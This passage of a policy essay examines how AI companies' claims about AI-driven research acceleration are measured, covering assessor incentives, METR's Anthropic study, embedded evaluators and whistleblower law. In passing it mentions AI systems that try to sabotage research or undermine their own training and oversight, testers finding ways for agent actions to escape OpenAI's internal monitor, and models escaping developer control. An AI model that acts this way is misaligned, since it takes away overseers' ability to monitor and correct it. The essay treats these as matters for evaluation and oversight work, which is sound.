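A company can also reduce what employees lose by being honest. If researchers fear losing their jobs for showing that a model can do their work, the company can promise to keep employing them.

Manufacturers have made such promises. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, has long combined piece rates with a guarantee of continued work for established employees, though it can move them to other tasks. Toyota offered its permanent workers secure jobs while asking them to suggest ways to do the work with fewer people. Both companies are known for getting good ideas from factory workers, but they also did many other things that could explain this, including sharing profits through bonuses, so the effect of the guarantee is unclear. AI companies also lack the protection from competition that Carmichael and Macleod thought had helped Lincoln Electric.

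The cost of a guarantee depends on how many people the company would otherwise dismiss. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers who each earn $500,000 a year, and it promises two years' salary to anyone whose work AI takes over. If it can find nothing useful for 100 of them to do, the promise costs $100 million, about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The numbers in this example are invented, but they suggest that a leading company could afford a time-limited guarantee. A promise of a job for life would cost much more, and employees would have good reason to doubt it.

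If the company guarantees pay only to people whose work has been automated, it may dispute whether AI caused a dismissal, and someone who wants to leave has a reason to exaggerate what the model can do. Paying the same amount after any dismissal not caused by misconduct avoids both problems. Many AI researchers would lose more in unvested stock than in salary, so the guarantee would have to cover that stock too. It still wouldn't protect their standing or their enjoyment of the work.

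### Paying people to show what a model can do

In Sialkot, offering workers about a month's pay to demonstrate the new die helped persuade some firms to adopt it. An AI company could similarly pay a researcher who shows that a model can do part of their job, provided a colleague can reproduce the result.

A bonus of one month's pay might not be enough. If a researcher expects that losing the job would cost them two years' pay, that bonus offsets an increase of only about 4 percentage points in the chance of losing it. Someone who thinks the demonstration raises that chance by 10 points would need 2.4 months' pay, or $100,000 on a $500,000 salary. A job guarantee would reduce the bonus needed, because the researcher would have less to lose.

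Such payments would also attract mostly reports of the model succeeding. Researchers might try a task 20 times and submit the one success, so the company would have to ask for every attempt and pay equally well for a careful demonstration of failure. Fifty awards a year at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, and colleagues would have to spend time checking the results. The program would produce evidence about particular tasks, but someone would still have to decide how much those tasks contribute to overall progress.

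### Separating the assessors from the launch

The people who write the company's assessment have more influence than survey respondents, so their incentives matter more. A company could keep their bonuses independent of release dates and sales, and have a board committee decide their promotions instead of managers who are waiting to launch a model. This would cost little, but a committee that rarely sees the assessors' work may judge it badly.

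No AI company appears to have published a comparison of assessments made under different pay arrangements. But practicing auditors showed bias after merely imagining whom they worked for, so bias can arise without a bonus. Removing launch bonuses is still worthwhile, but it probably leaves much of an assessor's loyalty in place.

Even without a launch bonus, an assessor with $10 million in Anthropic shares has a financial interest in how a launch goes. The company could pay new assessors entirely in cash. If ten of them would otherwise have received $1 million a year each in stock, this would cost $10 million a year in cash, and probably more to make up for losing the chance of a rise in the share price. Removing this interest is harder for existing staff, because they can sell their shares only in stages. An assessor hired from outside might own no shares, but would start with less experience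 of the company's models.

Career plans can bring the pressure back. An assessor who hopes to join a product team next year has a reason not to annoy its manager. The company could bar such moves for two years, but it might then struggle to recruit good researchers as assessors.

An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company in other ways. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

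## Who should measure instead, and with what data?

Even an assessor who owns no shares will get biased figures if the colleagues who supply them are biased. A company can avoid part of this problem by relying less on what its researchers say and more on records of what they did. It can also let outsiders examine those records, though the outsiders may depend on the company in other ways.

### Measures that don't rely on opinion

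Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation and its effects. Some measure the AI systems, such as their benchmark scores, their attempts to sabotage research and the actions they are allowed to take without human approval. Others measure how well people oversee these systems, such as the share of AI-written work that turns out to contain errors. Two are staff surveys, one about productivity and one about AI's part in major decisions such as launching a training run. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate AI's part in those decisions to protect their reputations.

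Six of the metrics depend much less on anyone's opinion, but a company could still misread or manipulate them.

If AI agents do more of a company's research, they will probably use more of its computing power. The company could therefore track the share that goes to running models for its own staff, rather than training new models or serving customers. If this share rose from 10% to 30% in a year, agents might be doing much more research, or staff might be leaving them running to look busy, as some did at Amazon and Meta. The share could also fall while automation increases, if a new model does the same work with less computing power. The company would have to decide how to count an agent that is running an experiment, since moving such jobs from "agents" to "experiments" would lower the figure without changing anyone's work.

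Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending

A company's capital share, the fraction of its spending that goes to computing, should rise as AI takes over work that the company used to pay people to do. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If chip prices rise by half, its computing bill becomes $9 billion and its capital share 69%, although its research hasn't changed. At the original chip prices, if $2 billion of the $4 billion is employee stock and the company leaves it out, the capital share is 75%. A company that wanted to seem less automated could include the stock and value it generously.

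Outsiders can more easily check how many researchers a company employs, because many researchers list their employer on LinkedIn. A falling number would suggest that AI is replacing researchers, but the number could also rise while AI takes over more of their work, because a company may keep hiring until AI can do the last step. The company could also lower the count by reclassifying researchers as product engineers.

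Time logs would show how researchers' work is changing. Software could record their screens and use AI to sort what they do into activities such as writing code, reading papers and reviewing AI output. A shift from writing code to instructing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation. But the software wouldn't record a problem solved on a walk, and it can't measure how much effort reviewing takes. Researchers would also know they were being monitored. Factory workers slowed down when they were timed and the result affected their pay, and researchers might also change how they work if the company used the logs to decide whose job to automate.

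Of the six, only controlled trials can show directly that AI caused a difference. A company could give the same kinds of tasks to people with AI, people without it, and AI alone. But it is hard to find people who will work without AI, and this spoiled METR's second trial. METR thinks that trial probably missed the most active AI users, the people an AI company would most want to measure. Comparing AI alone with existing human results is much cheaper. But AI alone does best on well-defined tasks and people with AI do best on long, vague ones, so whoever chooses the tasks strongly influences the result.

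Compute efficiency measures AI progress itself by tracking how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed score, so needing half as much is a 2x improvement. However, the same invention can improve efficiency by different amounts at different scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A company could honestly report either figure. It could also raise its score by training on material that resembles the test. Efficiency gains could also come from AI, more researchers or better data, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

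Distorting several of these figures consistently is harder than distorting one. If agents were doing more of the research, they would use more computing, researchers would spend more time checking the agents' work, and efficiency should eventually improve faster. If staff were only trying to look busy, computing use would rise but efficiency would not improve any faster. Even accurate figures would often come late, because most of these metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and want independent organizations to check the results.

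*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that such metrics don't tell a company when to act. It notes that OpenAI already reports how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but hasn't set a level that would trigger limits. It is also unclear whether a falling rate means that agents are making fewer mistakes, since it could mean that people have stopped checking.

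Bodkin and colleagues propose instead that an auditor choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. These audits were designed for safety, but they could also test a researcher's account of who did the work. Someone who claims an idea but can't explain it is probably taking credit for the model's work. A good explanation is weaker evidence that the idea was the researcher's own, since a researcher can study the model's idea before the meeting.

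### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic used several of these kinds of data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented." That access included forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding the company up.

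METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic narrowed METR's assessment of the company by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this by then, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result.

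Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

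Anthropic's newer internal models continued the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees gained access to it, which no outsider could have done with published data.

When METR included models from other developers in its analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. How far to trust the 1.9x figure depends heavily on which explanation is right, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

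### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

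The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, but it matters for Anthropic's threshold, which compares the pace of progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying progress by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67. That factor would be 2 if AI accounted for all of the increase, and about 1.43 if it accounted for 60%.

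This calculation is crude because it treats the causes as additive and ignores the help researchers already got from AI before October 2025. Counting that help would raise the factor. But the calculation shows that even a study with eleven weeks of access to company data needs a judgment about causes. METR had to base that judgment partly on interviews with people who have a stake in the answer, though it could compare their accounts with internal data, which a survey alone doesn't allow.

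### Why the staff poll gave 12x

In October's Slack polls about how fast people work, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12x. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in a period when staff already had some help from AI. These are different measurements, so the gap between them doesn't show that staff exaggerated sixfold.

Suppose a researcher takes one day to set up an experiment that runs for five days. If AI makes the setup 12 times as fast, the whole experiment takes about 5.1 days instead of 6, which is only 1.18 times as fast. The researcher can use the saved time to set up more experiments, but only if the company has enough computing power to run them. Some of those experiments will also fail or turn out not to matter. A researcher could therefore be right about the 12x speedup in setup even if the company's models improve at much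 less than 12 times the earlier rate.

The polls could still be badly wrong. METR's study didn't measure how long the same people take with and without AI, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 12x figure.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of what was redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

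Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is plausible, because a competitor would like to know which parts of Anthropic's research had become faster and what was still slowing it down. People who worry about a race between AI companies might also prefer to keep that secret. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

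Outsiders can't tell whether each redaction was necessary, and Anthropic, which made them, was two weeks from selling shares to the public. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

A neutral expert could decide which redactions are justified, after hearing from the company and the evaluator. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted material after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors. That would come too late to affect decisions about current models, but it would let other researchers check whether METR had judged the evidence well.

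Several weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) gave a broader reason for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argued that it is too early to speak of "auditing" AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Unlike accountants, who can apply agreed rules to a company's books, AI evaluators are still working out their rules, and they can't do that well if other researchers never see the evidence.

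### Who could do the measuring?

The same data could go to an internal team that reports to research leaders, an internal team that reports to the board, an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access) or a government examiner. The table lists the usual strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement.

| Who measures | Access to data | Who can restrict or end the work | What the public learns |
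|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team under research leaders | Widest and fastest | The leaders whose work it measures | What the company chooses to publish |
| Internal team under the board | Wide, if the board insists | The board | What the company chooses to publish |
| Embedded evaluator | What the agreement allows | The company | The evaluator's findings, after any redactions |
| Government examiner | What the law requires | Lawmakers and agency heads | Often little, because examinations are confidential |

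An internal team under the research leaders can get an answer quickly and knows which data to distrust. But those leaders have a personal interest in the result and influence the team's pay and promotions. The US military had a similar problem when the services that developed weapons also tested them, so in 1983 Congress created an operational test office in the Pentagon. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the developers. A major weapon can't enter full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon would work in combat.

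An AI company could copy this by having its assessment team report to the board. A research leader could then no longer change the team's conclusion or replace its head. Directors may own shares too, so at Anthropic it might be better for the team to report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

The military example also shows the limits of a separate reporting line. The test office can criticize a weapon but can't stop its production. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, the manufacturer had already delivered more than 900. AI companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so an assessment timed to the release may come after the model has already sped up research. And in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office to 46 people, about half its previous size. A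 company's board could likewise shrink an internal team whose findings it disliked.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may have to set up their teams before they know what the standards require. Unless the standards rule it out, a company could have its team report to the head of research. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy.

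### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on October 15. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems close to what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

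A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI describes the program as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not produce an estimate of how far the company has automated its research.

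OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program falls short of Altman's promise, although it may satisfy the White House accord. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because it lets readers tell whether an evaluator who found nothing was allowed to look.

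Outsiders can find problems that insiders have missed, even in a short visit. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities were easier to demonstrate than how much AI accelerates R&D, because a tester can show that a particular action escapes the monitor.

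Embedded evaluators could also take over the staff surveys. Redwood Research suggested that a third party should ideally survey or interview Anthropic's employees, managers and leaders and report the results. An outsider could ask the same questions at several companies. Respondents would still have a stake in the answer, but whoever writes the questions and summarizes the replies would no longer work for a company being assessed against a threshold.

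### How different is a bank examiner?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Their daily work may be similar, but their legal positions are very different. A US bank can't end an examination or refuse to show its books because it dislikes the examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees that banks must pay, so a bank can't punish a critical examiner by taking its business elsewhere.

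In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The lack of authority is the most important problem, because money could pay for more staff and stricter rules could limit the social ties, but METR would still have no legal power to demand data that Anthropic withholds.

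But the conclusion is too strong if a "meaningful check" includes telling the public that a company's statement was misleading. METR did this when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. A bank examiner usually couldn't have, because examination findings are confidential.

Government examiners can also have good information and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

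Expertise would be a bigger problem in AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision of US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models excludes generative and agentic AI, because these systems are new and changing fast. An AI examiner would therefore need new methods, and an agency would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they examine.

A government could start without a full inspectorate. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies confidentially report measures such as computing use and capital share, which officials could publish as industry-wide totals. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information, including the full METR report. A subpoena could obtain the redacted material, but members of Congress would need experts to interpret the data and would have to keep some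 of it secret.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on how to make outside auditors more honest. Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative over two years with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

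The researchers randomly placed about half of the factories in the new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then did back-checks, repeating some of the readings at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from selecting more honest people.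 Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution.

The researchers in Gujarat changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also involved a quantity that a second engineer could measure again, and these back-checks showed that some readings reported as just below the limit were false. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was also just below a limit, but no repeat measurement has shown it to be false.

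AI evaluators have only some of the features that the researchers introduced:

| Feature in Gujarat | Closest equivalent at AI companies |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None, since Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Partial, since METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic |
| Back-checks on a random sample | No routine system, and outsiders can't repeat METR's full analysis |
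| Extra pay for accuracy | None announced |

Randomly assigning evaluators would be difficult with so few qualified organizations, though companies could agree on a list of five or six and let a third party choose one at random. A central fund would be easier to create. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so evaluation on this scale doesn't need direct payments from the company under review. If AI companies paid a compulsory fee into a common fund, evaluators would also depend less on donors.

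Back-checks would also be feasible. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks), so repeating a fifth of it would take between five and six. A second team with the same access could check which models METR had included, whether it had recorded their scores correctly and whether the redacted evidence supported its conclusions. But the second team should not lose pay for reaching a different overall figure. Estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the assumptions, so two careful teams could disagree without either making a mistake.

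### What evaluators still stand to lose

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze data. The tokens make METR much less dependent on Anthropic than a fee would, and METR could end this dependence by buying them with donated money.

Conflicts of interest involving possible future jobs are harder to deal with. One member of METR's team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that METR could still answer "No" for this study to a question about conflicts in AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent AI evaluations. The question covers only staff who work for the company while evaluating it, not job offers, recent employment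 or past consulting. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and a cooling-off period. US law similarly makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined. Such rules would be especially useful at a company whose employees hold an average of about $44 million in equity, but they could make evaluators harder to recruit.

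An evaluator may also have ties to a competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't expressly forbid the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work. But a critical report about OpenAI would be easier to dismiss if OpenAI's main rival were an investor in the evaluator.

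Evaluators funded by donations can still have conflicts of interest, because their donors may own shares in AI companies. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose those holdings. Friendships can also create conflicts. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Applying those rules strictly would reduce bias, but it could also exclude many of the people who understand frontier AI research, because the field is small and many of them have worked or lived with someone at a leading company.

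Evaluators' dependence on companies for access would be the hardest to remove. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even if a company makes no threats but invites back only the evaluators it found reasonable, the most critical ones will gradually disappear from the record, and readers will see agreement among those who remain.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost its place at Anthropic because of its criticism. It published its objections to the 16-person survey in May, began the acceleration study in August and received employee-like access in October. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was also under pressure to show that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and it could change its mind. A contract that guaranteed several years of access, with an arbitrator to settle disputes, would make it harder for a company to remove a critic, but only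 a law could require the company to sign another contract when that one ended.

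## What protects an employee who says the official figure is wrong?

METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's figures because its agreement with the company allowed it to. An employee has no such agreement. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has read the private version of her company's risk report. The public version puts AI R&D acceleration at "less than 2x," but she knows the data and thinks the correct figure is 2.3x, which is above the company's capability threshold. She earns $500,000 a year and owns $10 million in company stock.

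She might disagree with colleagues who sincerely believe the figure is 1.9x. She might think the public wording hides doubts that the private version admits, as Anthropic's did in August. Or she might have seen a manager lower an estimate that the manager knew was right. Whistleblower laws help her most if someone lied and least if her colleagues made an honest mistake.

### What happens to people who speak up

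Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, in 7%. Employees come across evidence in their normal work that outsiders have to search for.

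Employees did not give their names in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those who did, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own accounts, and the sample leaves out those who decided speaking up wasn't worth the risk.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is most common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries, but healthcare fraud may be easier for staff to spot.

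Successful claimants in that sample collected $46.7 million on average, but the cases were against very large companies. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, which used a larger sample, put the expected reward at about $140,000. It also found that ordinary employees bore most of the financial costs, while middle and senior managers lost little. Our researcher would therefore probably risk more than her manager would by making the same complaint.

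Congress gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law led more employees to come forward, although their data ended only two years later.

### Do stock options buy silence?

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tests whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. Options lose value if bad news lowers the share price, so a company that is misreporting might grant more of them to discourage employees from speaking up. According to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*, the study covered 784 cases at 663 companies that shareholders had sued between 1996 and 2011.

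Fortune (2017) reported that companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that were not accused. Their grants fell by 32% once the alleged misreporting stopped. Among the accused companies, those that no insider exposed had granted 78% more options than those that an insider did expose (about 2.4% of total shares compared with 1.4%).

This pattern fits the theory that options discourage whistleblowing but doesn't prove it. A fast-growing company may hand out more options to attract staff, and its employees may be less suspicious because business seems to be going well. Generous companies may also have more contented employees, who would complain less even if they were paid in cash. The sample also excludes frauds that never came to light. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*,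 the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial."

Our researcher's stock could lose value if her objection became public. *Whistle-Blowing*, a study of companies whose employees accused them of financial misdeeds, found that their shares fell 2.8% relative to the market over the five days around the news. When the allegation was that a company had manipulated its earnings, shares fell 7.3%. On $10 million in stock, these would be losses of $280,000 and $730,000. She could lose less, or even gain, if investors welcomed a higher acceleration figure.

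Stock can also give people a reason to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes the argument that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it gets out of hand. The incentive depends on whether the researcher can sell her shares before the truth comes out. If she can't sell until February and expects the truth to come out in January, she gains nothing by keeping quiet. If she expects it to come out the following year, she can sell before then and may gain by keeping quiet.

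### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI used its employees' stock to discourage criticism much more directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in stock he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after media coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

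In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

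These changes let our researcher say publicly, at least after she leaves, that she thinks the figure is too low, but not publish the data that would persuade anyone. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

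A company can also keep some power over former employees through their stock without threatening to cancel it. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale and may worry about being left out. This is still the case at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees can increasingly sell on the open market, which gives the company less power over anyone who has left.

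Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

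### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the US law that comes closest to covering a misleading acceleration figure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

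LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, not only safety staff, is legally protected from retaliation for reporting such a statement to a government agency or a supervisor. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

But SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If our researcher's colleagues sincerely and reasonably estimate 1.9x, the company has not broken this rule, even if the true figure is 2.3x. If a manager knowingly lowered the estimate, the exception would not apply. Misleading wording is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether "less than 2x" is materially misleading when the company privately thinks a higher figure is plausible.

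She would also have to show that the figure concerns something the law covers. Anthropic's factor-of-2 threshold, for example, is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The company published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. A false statement about the threshold might therefore not count as a false statement about the framework, though it could still count as one about catastrophic risk.

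SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken the law, but only if the danger is extreme. The danger must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model escaping its developer's control, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Faster research alone doesn't qualify. METR's view of Anthropic's July models shows that a researcher could be right that the official figure is wrong and still have no catastrophic danger to report.

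This part of the law covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that a court could read this broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. An employee who helped write the risk report would have a good claim to be covered, while a researcher who trains models and happened to read the report would have a weaker one. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

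An employee's protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her if she goes to a journalist, even in an emergency, and it doesn't name outside evaluators among the people she can safely tell. Telling a METR employee who works in the same building could therefore be riskier than telling the attorney general. Federal trade secrets law lets her show confidential material to a government official or her lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

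If the company retaliates against an employee for her report, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Her right to sue protects her much more, because once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

California may soon strengthen its AI safety rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules on embedded auditors, mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state announced its next steps on November 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and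 colleagues, 2026) says California still needs to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own research.

### New York, Europe and Washington

The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, the law firm Davis Polk confirms. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original law included a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed it in the March amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

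A researcher in New York could still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is in some ways better than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. But she would have to explain how a wrong estimate of AI R&D acceleration endangers someone.

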